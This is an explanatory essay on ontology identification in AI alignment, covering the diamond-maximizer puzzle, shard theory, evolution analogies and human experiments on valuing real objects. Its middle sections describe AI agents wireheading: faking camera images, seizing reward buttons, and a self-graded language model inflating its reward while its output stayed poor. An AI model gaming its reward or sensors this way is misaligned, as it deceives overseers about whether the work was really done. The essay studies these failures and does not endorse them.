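# Human attachment to real objects as evidence that ontology identification is solvable

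## What is ontology identification, and why is it thought hard?

Ontology identification is the problem of tying an agent's goal to the intended things in the world when nobody knows in advance how the agent will represent the world, or when its way of doing so may change. An agent here is anything that acts to bring about a goal, whether a person, an animal or a computer program. The problem comes from AI alignment, the study of how to build machines that pursue the goals their makers intended.

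To plan, an agent needs a world model, the part of a mind that represents how things are and predicts what will happen. Every world model has an ontology, the set of things and properties it uses to represent the world. A chemist's ontology contains atoms and bonds, while a jeweller's contains stones, cuts and flaws. Both can correctly predict what will happen if someone drops a ring. But an instruction about bonds doesn't refer to anything in the jeweller's model, however good that model is.

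Writers on the subject usually assume that an artificial agent's goal is a utility function, a rule that scores each way the world might be, with higher scores for better outcomes. The agent predicts each plan's outcome, applies the rule to its predictions and picks the plan with the highest score. The rule therefore applies to the agent's representation of the world, not the world itself, so whoever writes the rule has to use terms that the representation contains.

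### The diamond puzzle

The usual example is a program that creates as much diamond material as possible, which Yudkowsky (2015) asked for in *Diamond maximizer*, an entry on the alignment website Arbital. He chose diamond because it has a precise physical definition. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms with covalent bonds (bonds of shared electrons) to exactly four other carbon atoms. Because the goal is this precise, a failure to achieve it can't be blamed on vagueness, as a failure to make people happy might be.

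In the puzzle, the program also has unlimited computing power, so slow hardware can't explain any failure. A simplified version on the *diamond maximizer* page also removes rival agents and puzzles about self-reference, and Yudkowsky thought it plausible that the main remaining difficulty was ontology identification.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes two kinds of ignorance that could still make the programmers fail. First, they might not know what diamonds are ultimately made of. A carbon nucleus has six protons, and protons consist of quarks, but quarks may not be the last layer. Second, even if they knew exactly what diamonds are, they might not know which of the numbers inside the machine represent them.

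### A goal written in atoms

Suppose the programmers live in 1900, and know about atoms but not about nuclei. Arbital imagines an agent whose world model has a record for every atom, containing a code for the element (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The programmers can then write the goal in one line of code that counts the carbon records listing exactly four other carbon records. Their task is far easier than it would be with any real system, because they can read the agent's model directly and know what each entry stands for.

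Then the agent runs experiments and discovers the nucleus. Its world model undergoes an ontological shift, a change in its basic terms, from atoms to protons, neutrons and electrons. The diamonds in the ground haven't changed, but the new model has no 6-records, so the counting rule returns zero for every future the agent now thinks likely. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) argues that the agent might become indifferent among all outcomes in the physics it now believes, and that the tiny probability it still gives to a world where carbon atoms are basic would then determine what it does.

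Suppose, for example, that the agent gives nuclear physics a probability of 0.999 and gives the remaining 0.001 to a strange alternative of the sort Arbital describes. In this alternative, the world consists of indivisible atoms, and a giant computer built from them simulates nuclear physics and feeds the results to the agent's instruments. A plan to turn a coal seam into a million diamonds scores zero under both theories, because the rule finds no 6-records under nuclear physics and the coal seam is only a simulation under the alternative. A plan to add one properly bonded carbon atom outside the giant computer, if there is an outside, scores 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. The agent would therefore prefer the second plan, though it is hard to predict what it would do in practice.

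The agent's scoring rule would still count 6-records after the agent discovered the nucleus. The agent would no doubt work out that carbon atoms are nuclei with six protons, and it might even work out that its programmers would like it to go on making diamonds, but these beliefs would only improve its predictions. Somebody has to supply the step from the new belief to a new rule. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding, and its page on the problem doesn't include even a candidate formula for it.

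The step also involves decisions that never came up under the old goal. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but those of carbon-14 have eight. A definition of diamond written in 1900 doesn't settle whether the agent should make diamonds of carbon-14. Yudkowsky's definition does, because it accepts any number of neutrons, but he knew about neutrons when he wrote it. Arbital compares the case with chimpanzees. People who had sorted the world only into persons and non-persons learn that minds have parts, and that a chimpanzee has some of the parts and lacks others. They must then decide how much to care about chimpanzees, and learning more biology will not settle that.

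*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) is an early formal statement of the problem, and Soares credits de Blanc with introducing it. De Blanc's example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on the motion of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it is no longer obvious how to score anything by that goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, an ontological shift after which a goal no longer clearly applies to anything.

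De Blanc also worked through a case small enough to compute, in which an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and aims to stand in the rightmost one. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc looked for a translation that would match each cell of the new model to cells of the old one, so that either model could stand in for the other as closely as possible. In the best of ten runs, his program matched the two ends to the two ends and split the middle cell about evenly between the old interior cells. Under this translation, the agent's goal is to stand at the right end, which is what most people would have said. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and warned that it would not be practical for large ontologies. The corridor is also an easy example because the agent can sense directly, in both models, when it has reached the right-hand wall, whereas there is no comparable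 sensor for carbon bonds.

Ontology identification would probably become a problem before an agent discovered any new physics. An agent with limited resources would not model everything atom by atom. In Arbital's example, it would think about an aeroplane's wings when doing aerodynamics and its atoms when doing chemistry. Such an agent could find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it learned anything new about what diamonds are, and a goal tied to the old representation would then lose its connection to diamonds. The programmers also could not count on being able to read the new representation. Everitt and Hutter (2016) point out in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* that a utility function normally has to work with the agent's internal representation, and that when this is opaque to the designers, as in a neural network, they may find it very hard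 to write a good utility function by hand.

### A goal written in camera images

Whatever the agent comes to believe about physics, its camera keeps delivering the same kind of signal. De Blanc notes that a programmer can avoid ontological crises entirely by defining the agent's goal in terms of such sensory inputs.

The temptation to write goals about sensory inputs instead of objects is strongest with AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Roughly, AIXI considers every computer program that might predict its inputs and gives more weight to the simple ones that predict well. One of the programs it favors might contain an atom-by-atom model of the room, and the designers would still not know how to extract the number of diamonds from it. They do know that the program's outputs are predictions of the camera's next signal, so they can write a goal about camera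 images but not one about diamonds.

A picture of a diamond looks much the same on camera as a real diamond. An agent with a camera could make ten real diamonds and lay them in front of it, or it could hold up a picture of a hundred.

| Plan | Diamonds in the predicted image | Diamonds in the predicted world |
|---|---|---|
| Make ten gems | 10 | 10 |
| Show the camera a hundred fakes | 100 | 0 |

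If the goal is to maximise diamonds in the image, the agent chooses the fakes, which score 100, over real gems, which score 10, whereas if the goal is to maximise diamonds in the world, it makes the gems, because the fakes score 0. Even if faking the image worked only one time in five and otherwise left it blank, the expected number of diamonds in the image would be 0.2 × 100 = 20, twice the number from making gems. An agent with the first goal would prefer to make gems only if the chance of successfully faking the image fell below one in ten.

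The two versions of the agent differ only in which column they use. Both can share one world model, which correctly predicts that the second plan produces no gems, so the agent is not confused about what that plan would do.

Everitt and Hutter put the same contrast in symbols. Write B(s | a) for the probability the agent gives to ending up in state s if it takes action a, and B(r | s) for the probability that its instruments will deliver the reading r in that state. An agent that cares about readings ranks actions by

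V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r,

summed over all states and readings. An agent that cares about the state of the world ranks them by

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · u(s),

summed over states, where u is its utility function. The reading r does not appear in the second formula, so the agent gains nothing by tampering with the instrument. Their own illustration is chess. An agent of the second kind tries to reach a winning position, while a sufficiently intelligent agent of the first kind modifies its sensors to report a win.

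The reading is very often a reward, the signal in a brain or a trained network that strengthens or weakens whatever produced recent behaviour. Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes a person who wants a machine to put an apricot on a plate, and who presses a reward button whenever she sees one there. The reward is a proxy, something that usually accompanies the intended object and that an agent can pursue in its place. While the machine is weak, it can only get the reward by fetching an apricot, so nobody can tell from its behaviour whether it is pursuing the apricot or the reward. A more capable machine could instead make fake apricots, take over the button, or change how the button affects the signal.

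Fake apricots exploit the proxy without tampering with the apparatus. The other options are wireheading, which means taking control of one's own reward signal or sensors instead of changing the world. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) traces the term to 1954 experiments in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected natural rewards such as food. The term's boundaries are a little fuzzy. Africa and Ting reserve it for tampering with the measurement itself. They use the broader term "reward hacking" for a robotic gripper that learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped the object. The picture in front of the camera counts as wireheading because the agent has taken control of what its sensor receives.

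Africa and Ting also produced a modest version of the effect. They trained two small language models on simple tasks and, in one condition, used each model's grade for its own work as its reward. On summarising news articles, one model's reward climbed to about 0.95 out of 1 while the measured quality of its summaries was near 0.05. With outside grading, reward and quality were both about 0.20. The model only had to write down a high number, a habit that training strengthened, which is far simpler than scheming to capture its camera. Still, the result shows that high reward can accompany poor task performance when the learner controls the measurement. It does not show whether training on reward generally produces agents that value the reward itself.

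Collecting more examples would not obviously help. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that must infer from its rewards what its makers find satisfactory. The agent may conclude that they find the sending of the reward itself satisfactory, and no observation can refute that. Each real apricot came with a button press, so each example fits both hypotheses equally well.

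The obvious remedy is to score the agent on the right-hand column of the table. But filling in that column requires finding the diamonds in the agent's world model, which raises the problem of the missing 6-records again. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) lists this as an open technical problem, namely how to locate a goal stated in one ontology within a world model that may use another.

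A commenter on Arbital's page disputed this way of posing the problem. They argued that the puzzle is an artefact of the diamond example, which is so simple that it tempts people to write the goal by hand, though everyone agrees that this is hopeless for anything that matters. A machine that had learned what "programmer" refers to could presumably learn what it refers to under a new physics in the same way. This seems a fair complaint about hand-written goals, but the commenter granted that getting agents to care about things in the world is still a real problem.

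De Blanc ended his paper by saying that people face ontological crises too, and that someone should find out how they deal with them. A four-year-old knows no chemistry, and nobody has written her a definition of anything. Yet she can want her own mother and want back the particular stone she left on the beach, and she would not accept a photograph in place of either.

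## What does the argument from human attachment claim?

Alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope based an argument on the everyday fact that people want real mothers and real stones. They made it in *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment* (July 2022), the first post in *Shard Theory*, a series by Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022). The series is named for their view that a person's values consist of many shards, which are learned influences on decisions, each active in certain contexts.

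The post is mainly about how researchers should choose what to work on. Working out how to make an idealised agent maximise diamonds may be a good first step towards safe AI, but the problem is not guaranteed to have a compact solution, or one that would help with any machine people could build. But some people already value diamonds, and something caused them to. The question of how a given person came to value diamonds therefore has an answer, even though nobody can yet give it in full.

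Turner and Pope compare this with looking for a lost phone. The phone must be somewhere, and some chain of events took it there, so its owner does better to retrace her day than to search the park just because phones sometimes turn up in parks.

They also imagine an alien who comes across humans and sees them as "protein computers" that already care about one another and about objects around them. An alien with an alignment problem of its own would presumably want to know how these machines came to care before trying to solve the problem from first principles. Human researchers can study the same machines but are perhaps too used to them to notice. If the machines prove too hard to understand for now, Turner would return to them after each major advance, such as the discovery of how neural networks improve with size.

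### The premises

Turner and Pope did not number their premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Some people value particular things outside their own minds, such as diamonds or their families, and go on valuing them when they learn what those things are made of.
2. People are physical systems, so some causal process led them to value those things.
3. Their genes did not contain the finished desires, so much of that process was learning within a lifetime, guided by fairly crude rewards.
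4. Learning within a lifetime resembles the training of AI systems closely enough that an explanation of the first would help with the second.

Therefore at least one real process grounds desires in external things, and studying it is a promising way to find out how to do the same in a machine. (Grounding is the link between a concept or desire in a mind and the thing in the world that it is about.)

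The first premise is an empirical claim about people, and a sceptic could say that people value only the experiences that diamonds and families give them. The third premise depends on what genes can specify, since no genome contains a picture of the mother a particular child will have.

Hardly anyone would dispute the second premise, that an explanation of how people come to value diamonds is guaranteed to exist. But a researcher might not be able to use that explanation. It might be very long, as a causal explanation of the shape of Norway's coastline would be, or depend on peculiarities of the brain that no engineer could copy.

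Turner and Pope want an explanation of a trait such as kindness to describe how it works in a person's head. It would name the reward circuits involved, the childhood experiences that activated them, and the thoughts that the resulting rewards strengthened, so that an engineer could try to reproduce the process. Saying that evolution favoured kindness is not enough, because that only gives a reason for the trait to have spread.

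Some readers thought the post unfair to the older, more mathematical approach. One replied that a method for making a computable version of AIXI value diamonds might well carry over to other designs, and that researchers sometimes just need a formal model to work with. Turner asked what evidence had singled out that model or that way of posing the problem. He later added a note to the post saying that he was not arguing against the ontology identification framing in general. Turner's claim is about where insight is likely to be found, so a reader could accept all of it and still work on de Blanc's corridors.

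### Four conclusions of rising strength

It is easy to slide from the modest claim that people manage to care about things to the much bolder claim that engineers could make a machine do so. At least four different conclusions are in play:

- (a) Minds that care about external things are possible.
- (b) A learning process with crude reward can produce such minds.
- (c) A designer can produce a mind that cares about a target chosen in advance.
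- (d) The mind will go on caring about that target when it is far more capable than any human.

One person who really cares about her mother is enough to show that a mind can care about something in the world. This counts against the view, if anyone holds it, that an agent can only pursue its own sense data. It does not contradict the researchers who described ontology identification as an open problem, since they already assumed that goals about the world are coherent.

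If the third premise is true, the human case also directly supports the claim about crude reward. The brain's built-in rewards respond to things like sweetness, warmth and pain. As far as anyone knows, no reward circuit detects diamonds or one's own grandmother, yet people come to value both. However, these rewards have always acted on a human brain during a human upbringing, so the human case leaves open what they would do to a very different learner.

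The human case does not directly support the claim about a chosen target, because nobody decided before the four-year-old was born that she should love a particular stone on a particular beach. It also does not directly support the claim that the attachment would last, because no person has ever become far more capable than a human, and opinions about what would happen then are largely predictions.

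Ontology identification requires the third conclusion, that a designer could choose what a machine cares about. A machine that came to care deeply about something other than the designer's target would be a failure, however well grounded its desire. So most of the dispute over the argument is about whether the human case supports this conclusion, even indirectly.

### Evolution as a failed attempt to aim

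Yudkowsky thinks the human case supports the opposite conclusion. *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 "List of Lethalities" from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, gives numbered reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. In item 19 he says no one knows how to use loss functions (the measures of error that training reduces), sensory inputs or rewards to make something inside a system "point at particular things within the environment". He thinks existing methods work, at best, for goals about the sense data and the reward themselves, which a powerful agent could satisfy by wireheading.

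In the same item, Yudkowsky grants that humans "ended up pointing to their environments at least partially", though he adds that they also have plenty of motives directed at their own internal states. He offers this as an example of something that can happen by accident. So he accepts that minds can care about external things, and he could accept that crude reward sometimes produces such minds. But he denies that anyone has a method for producing them deliberately.

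Elsewhere on MIRI's list, Yudkowsky describes an optimising process that did have something like a target. Throughout human ancestry, natural selection favoured only inclusive reproductive fitness, roughly success at passing on one's genes, whether through one's own children or through relatives who carry the same genes. It produced humans, who want food, sex and company, and who invented contraception. Yudkowsky calls this the only known case of an outer optimisation process producing general intelligence, and the humans it produced did not adopt its target.

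He also gives a reason to expect this to happen again. The world corrects false beliefs, as when an ape misjudges the distance to a branch and falls out of the tree, but it doesn't correct desires in the same way. Before contraception, an ancestor who wanted sex had about as many children as one who wanted descendants would have had, so selection did not favor one desire over the other. The two desires led to different numbers of children only when circumstances changed.

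On this view, people count as successfully grounded only because we name the target after seeing what they care about. Suppose each child grows up to care about one of a hundred kinds of external thing, all equally likely. An observer who waits to see which kind it is and then calls it the target will record a success for every child, while one who picks diamonds beforehand will record a success for about one in a hundred.

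Anyone can predict before a baby is born that she will probably love whoever brings her up, and parents who set out to raise supporters of a certain football club often succeed. These targets are named in advance, which weakens the objection. But parents start with a child who already has human rewards and will learn human concepts mostly unaided, whereas the designer of a machine has to supply the rewards and cannot assume the machine will learn the concepts.

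### Learning within one lifetime

Pope, in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), replied that evolution is the wrong comparison. Evolution shapes minds indirectly, by adjusting genes that set up a learning process and some reward circuits. The learning process then shapes the mind. Once we know how a person learns, what her brain rewards and what surroundings she grew up in, we can learn nothing more about her values from evolution. Gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network, adjusts the network's connections directly, much as learning adjusts a brain's. Pope adds that a genome has far fewer adjustable parts than a brain or even a present-day network, and that the number of adjustable parts greatly affects how a system learns.

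His most interesting reason is that evolution could not have succeeded anyway. No ancestral human had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so none could come to value it, and selection can only favour a trait that some individuals have more of than others. A standard result in population genetics, the Price equation, makes the point exact. Let w be an individual's number of offspring and z the strength of its desire for fitness as such. The change that selection makes to the average of z in one generation is

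Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where w̄ is the average number of offspring. If z is zero in everybody, the covariance is zero too, and the desire cannot spread however fierce the competition to reproduce.

This is a good answer to the objection that evolution missed its target. But if attachments form only around concepts the learner already has when the rewards arrive, a designer who wants a machine to value diamonds must make sure it has the concept of a diamond at the right moment in training. Pope thinks people mostly value things that are easy to form concepts of, which is encouraging if the goal is a machine that values diamonds or dogs. One reader asked him about people who value doing what is right, when even professional philosophers disagree about what that is. When there are several rival concepts, it isn't clear what would make training settle on the intended one.

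Pope also points out that humanity evolved once, whereas billions of people have each formed values. People share most of their biology, so these billions of cases are not independent. If every pair of n outcomes has a correlation of ρ, their average is as informative as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent outcomes. With a correlation of only 0.1, eight billion people would provide about as much information as ten independent cases. That is still more than one case, and researchers can observe children learning today, whereas they can't observe ancestral apes.

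Turner adds that people do not adopt the target of their own reward system either. Pope expects that most people would not press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward but killed a beloved relative. He explicitly does not claim that this kind of alignment is easy. The mismatch is good for grounding because people end up caring about things beyond the reward signal. But it also means that a designer cannot assume a machine will come to value whatever the reward was meant to measure.

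*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* offers a different defence, that evolution did not fail. Human intelligence could have driven the species extinct, and instead it enormously increased reproductive success. That is true so far, but people achieved this success without wanting it, so it is not evidence about ontology identification, which concerns what an agent's goal refers to.

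In 2022 Pope gave human learning about 60% of the weight in his thinking about how training shapes values, and evolution about 4%. The rest went to other sources, including machine learning experiments, to which he later shifted a good deal of weight. A commenter on *the evolution argument sucks* likewise ranked lifetime learning above evolution as a comparison, and experiments on language models above both.

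### How freely could a designer choose?

Turner and Pope seem to differ about whether an AI can be aligned to an arbitrary goal. Turner hoped to master alignment well enough to build an AI that produces diamonds and then, by adjusting the process, one that presses green buttons forever. Pope, in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, somewhat doubted that any method could do this for arbitrary goals. He thought that systems acquire goals through learning, and that these goals need not match what the training measured. For example, developers trained the language model GPT-4 to predict text, but in his view accurate prediction is not its goal.

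Pope would rather copy the process that gives people their values. He compares two ways to reproduce a painting. A photograph captures the colours more exactly, but a painter's copy may also share the texture of the brushwork and the smell of the paint, which the photographer never thought to record. Human values probably have features that nobody has listed, and copying their causes is more likely to preserve those features. Daniel Filan, the host, objected that a camera offers much finer control. Pope agreed that the analogy fails there, and said that no rival to deep learning was yet developed enough to offer such control over an intelligent machine.

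A designer who followed this plan would be choosing human values as a whole, and would not learn from it how to get diamonds. The plan might not reproduce even human values accurately. A commenter on *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe* worried that similar conditions could produce many sets of values that lead to similar behaviour, although maximising one set would be terrible by the standards of another. The reply was that nobody proposed to rerun evolution and hope for the best. Pope wanted a detailed causal model of how human values form, which a designer could use deliberately. In 2022 he and Turner could fill in only parts of that model.

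## Do people value the things themselves or the experiences they give?

A sceptic of Turner and Pope's argument can say that people value only the feelings that mothers and diamonds give them. Everyday behaviour rarely shows whether this is true, because a child who runs to her mother gets both the mother and the comfort. Philosophers and psychologists have therefore looked for cases, many of them imaginary, that separate the object from the feeling.

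### The experience machine

The best-known thought experiment comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In it, neuropsychologists could stimulate your brain so that you would feel as if you were writing a great novel or making a friend, while you were actually floating in a tank. Nozick asked whether you should plug in for life, and he presumed that nearly everyone would say no. In a 1989 version, he added that you would forget having plugged in, so the knowledge couldn't spoil your pleasure.

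Nozick was arguing against hedonism about well-being, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that the simplest form of his argument has a gap, because even if most people care about reality, it doesn't follow that everyone should. Most people care about wealth too, but that doesn't make it wrong not to. This gap doesn't affect Turner and Pope's argument, because its premise is only about what people actually value.

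Dan Weijers gave questionnaires about Nozick's thought experiment to four classes of first-year students, two in philosophy and two in marketing, and reported the results in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). Of the 79 who read Nozick's scenario, 66 (84%) preferred reality. But many of their reasons had little to do with reality. About a third of those who refused the machine worried about things the scenario had ruled out, such as the machine breaking down. Another 9% said it would be depressing to come out every two years to choose their next experiences, as users do in Nozick's 1974 version.

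### Waking up in the machine

In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a simulation. The operators had connected the wrong person and now offered a choice. You could stay connected and have your memory of the conversation removed, or you could "go back to your real life", in the wording quoted in *A response to experience machine* (2022). De Brigard split the students into three groups of 24 and told each group something different about that real life.

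| What the students learned about their real life | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They were in a maximum security prison | 13% |
| They were multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |

De Brigard's explanation was status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for things to stay as they are. In Nozick's scenario, people already live in reality, so someone who simply dislikes upheaval will turn the machine down and appear to value reality. If the same person were already inside the machine, she would want to stay there. The most striking evidence for this is the Monaco group, half of whom turned down a life that was both real and luxurious.

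But status quo bias can't easily explain all the answers. In De Brigard's scenario, 54% left the machine when they knew nothing about what awaited them, and about 41% left even when he stressed that life outside would be nothing like the life they knew. If people cared only about keeping what they had, only about 16% should have left, because about 84% stayed put in Nozick's scenario. The comparison is rough because the students and the details of the scenarios differed, but people seem to be drawn to reality even when it is unfamiliar.

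Another philosopher, Basil Smith, objected in 2011 that "bias" is the wrong word. People who leave De Brigard's machine lose everyone they know and have to start again, and it isn't irrational to want to avoid that. His objection seems right, but it makes the answers harder to interpret. A woman who stays for her simulated husband is loyal to someone, but it isn't clear whether he exists outside her own experience.

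Weijers tried to remove status quo bias by asking students what a stranger should do. The stranger, Boris, has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good. About 55% of the 77 students said he should choose the machine, compared with 16% who would plug in under Nozick's scenario. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers 2019) breaks this shift of about 40 percentage points into steps. Cutting distractions from the original story accounted for 16 points, and choosing for a stranger instead of oneself accounted for 12. The other 12 came from giving Boris a life already split between the machine and reality, the change aimed most directly at status quo bias.

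### How much is reality worth?

Boris's life in the machine is also far more enjoyable than his real one. A person could value reality and still think the extra pleasure outweighs it. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people online. This time 73 of them (90%) chose reality for him.

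According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this survey is badly flawed because it didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. The criticism is fair, but the missing option probably doesn't explain the result. Rowland asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said that it made no difference. If all 81 people had been indifferent and had chosen at random, the chance of 73 or more choosing reality would have been less than one in a trillion.

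A more serious difficulty is that people in Rowland's story give up no pleasure by choosing reality, so anyone who suspects that it might matter, even slightly, has a reason to choose it. The survey therefore shows that reality matters to most people, but not how much pleasure they would give up for it. Weijers's version, in which the machine offers much more pleasure, gives some idea. About 45% chose reality there, half of Rowland's figure.

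People don't seem to object to artificial pleasure as such. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven described a short version of the machine, 71% refused it. When they replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel better without changing what they perceive, 53% said yes. The pill leaves its user in the same world with the same friends, so this result fits the idea that many people object to losing touch with the world.

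In 2000 the philosopher Matthew Silverstein gave a deeper version of the sceptic's reply, arguing that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, including the desire to stay out of the machine. Turner and Pope could accept much of this, since on their own account rewards produce people's desires. But a desire can have pleasure among its causes without being a desire for pleasure. For example, a man may have come to love his daughter partly because her company was rewarding, and still want her to be safe after his death, when he will feel nothing.

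### Real families and simulated ones

Participants in most of these surveys are told to ignore the effects on their family and friends. That makes sense in a test of what is good for the chooser, but it excludes the attachments that matter here. When Guido Löhr surveyed philosophers in 2018, one who refused the machine wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son". In the literature on hedonism, such an answer counts as a failure to follow the instructions, but it is more useful evidence about whether people care about things outside their own minds than most answers that did follow the instructions.

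In later work, Weijers asked 140 American adults whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine that would contain enhanced copies of their favourite people, and 42% said they should. He asked another 101 adults to imagine that all their family and friends had already left for machines of their own, and would be out of contact whatever the participant chose. In this group, 68% said they should accept.

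Someone who wanted only the experience of her family's company would accept the machine in both cases, because it supplies that experience in both. The rise of 26 points suggests that about a quarter of people would refuse the machine while they could be with their real family, but accept copies once they couldn't. Status quo bias may explain part of the rise, since the second group had already lost the life they knew. Still, the answers fit well with a desire to be with particular people. Weijers concluded that people matter to us more than reality in general does.

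Mood also seems to matter. In Weijers (2018), *Experience Machine Experiments*, participants were asked how often they had felt depressed in the past week, and each step up in frequency was associated with odds of staying out of the machine that were 0.58 times as high. Weijers warned that he had tested many variables and had not yet corrected for that, so the figure is only suggestive. But people whose real lives were going badly would plausibly have less reason to hold on to them.

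### The copying machine

Children too young for Nozick's question can take part in a simpler experiment. Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom showed children aged three to six a machine that appeared to copy any object. It was really a conjurer's cabinet, with an assistant behind a screen who put in a matching item. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, a quarter of the children refused to let the researchers copy the toy or blanket they slept with, and most of those who agreed wanted the original back.

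A child might simply distrust the copying machine, or suspect that the copy would smell wrong. *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (Hood and Bloom, 2008) reported that children accepted a replacement for an ordinary favourite toy more readily than for an attachment object. It also described showing six-year-olds a metal goblet and a copy of it. Children who had heard that the original was special because it was silver thought the copy was worth just as much, while those who had heard that it once belonged to the Queen thought the original was worth more. General distrust of the machine should have lowered the copy's value in both groups.

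Hood also worked on an experiment with a hamster and its apparent duplicate. Most children thought the second hamster had the same physical features as the first, such as a broken tooth, but Scientific American reports that about half doubted it had the same memories. When the first hamster had a name, about 70% doubted its mental traits had carried over. So many young children think an exact physical copy can leave out something important.

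Adults treat objects with famous owners in much the same way. ScienceBlog's *George Clooney or Saddam Hussein?* mentions a buyer who paid $48,875 for Jackie Kennedy's tape measure. Newman, Diesendruck and Bloom (2011), in *Celebrity Contagion and the Value of Objects*, found that market demand plays a role, as buyers may hope to resell such things at a profit. But a belief in contagion, the idea that some trace of a person passes into the things they touch, mattered more.

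George Newman and Bloom followed this up by studying records from auctions of items that had belonged to the Kennedys, Marilyn Monroe and the fraudster Bernard Madoff. The more people expected the owner to have touched an item, the higher the bids for the well-liked owners' belongings and the lower the bids for Madoff's. *Researchers find people pay more at auctions* (2014) reports that in a second study they asked 435 volunteers how much they would bid for a celebrity's sweater. *Magical thinking in auction biding* (2014) reports that people offered substantially less for an admired person's sweater if it would be sterilised first, and more for a disliked person's.

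Sterilising a sweater doesn't change who owned it, so bidders who cared only about its history should have offered the same amount for a sterilised one. They seem to have wanted a residue of the owner, which probably doesn't exist in the form they imagined. This complicates the premise, because a person can sincerely want something outside her own mind and be wrong about whether it is there.

Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014), in *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, compared several kinds of original objects. They asked 241 American and Indian adults to imagine a machine that makes perfect copies, then to rate one original and its copy. Each score below, from 0 to 100, combines the person's estimate of the object's price, how much they would like to own it and whether they think it belongs in a museum.

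| Object | US original | US copy | Indian original | Indian copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting by a famous artist | 76 | 39 | 70 | 57 |
| John F. Kennedy's sweater | 79 | 29 | 60 | 49 |
| Dinosaur bone | 84 | 44 | 73 | 45 |
| Moon rock | 80 | 49 | 76 | 44 |

Americans preferred the original in every case. Indians cared much less than Americans about whether the painting and the sweater were originals, but roughly as much about whether the bone and the rock were. A second study of 609 people, which asked only about price, found the same broad pattern. How much an object's link to a famous person matters therefore appears to depend on culture, while both groups preferred things that really came from the distant past or the Moon. The copies also kept a good part of their value, so people cared about an object's physical qualities too.

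These preferences depend on an object's history, which the diamond puzzle leaves out. Yudkowsky's definition of diamond depends only on an object's present physical make-up. The child can value the blanket she has always slept with above a physically identical one, so no rule based only on how an object's atoms are arranged could represent what she wants.

### What does a diamond buyer want?

Laboratory-grown diamonds are a real-world counterpart to Hood and Bloom's copies. They are real diamonds, made of carbon in the same crystal lattice as mined ones, and a jeweller usually needs special instruments to tell the two apart. An agent that followed Yudkowsky's definition of diamond would have no preference between them.

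Diamond buyers as a group clearly value the things themselves. When the mining company De Beers launched a laboratory-grown brand in 2018, it charged $800 a carat, far less than the price of a comparable mined stone. In May 2025 it announced that it would close the brand, and said wholesale prices for laboratory-grown stones had fallen about 90% since the launch. Mined diamonds have lost value too, but they still sell for several times as much as laboratory-grown ones of similar size and quality.

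The price of grown stones fell largely because factories learned to make them cheaply, so the drop doesn't show that buyers came to like them less. The premium buyers still pay for mined stones is better evidence of what they value. If a mined stone costs $5,000 and a grown one of the same size and grade costs $500, someone who wanted only the crystal or its sparkle would save $4,500 by buying the grown one. Whoever pays the higher price must want something else, even if it is only a better chance of selling the ring later.

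That something else could be the stone's origin in the earth, its rarity or the status it confers. A mined diamond used to provide all of these, along with the substance and the sparkle, so buyers and sellers didn't have to ask which mattered. The table below separates them by showing which unusual stones would satisfy which buyers.

| What the buyer wants | A grown diamond | A perfect-looking imitation | A mined diamond, after a huge find makes them common | A mined diamond that everyone takes for grown |
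|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparkle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Substance | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Origin | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rarity | No | No | No | Yes |
| Status | Only if it passes as mined | Only if it passes as mined | No | No |

The sceptic is right about the buyer who wants sparkle, since any stone that gives her that experience will do. The other four want something beyond their own experience, but only the buyer who wants the substance cares about the material that the physical definition describes. The buyer who wants status cares what other people think. The buyer who wants rarity would be dismayed if a machine turned every coal seam into diamond, although that is what the machine in Yudkowsky's puzzle is supposed to do.

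Most buyers probably want both the object itself and the experiences it gives, and many could not say how much each matters to them. The price difference between an original and its copy doesn't reveal this either. Gjersoe and colleagues' moon rock is perhaps the closest experimental parallel, because it has no famous owner and its copy is physically perfect. Both groups rated the original more than 30 points higher than the copy. But the original was also rarer and more impressive to own, so even this result doesn't isolate the effect of origin.

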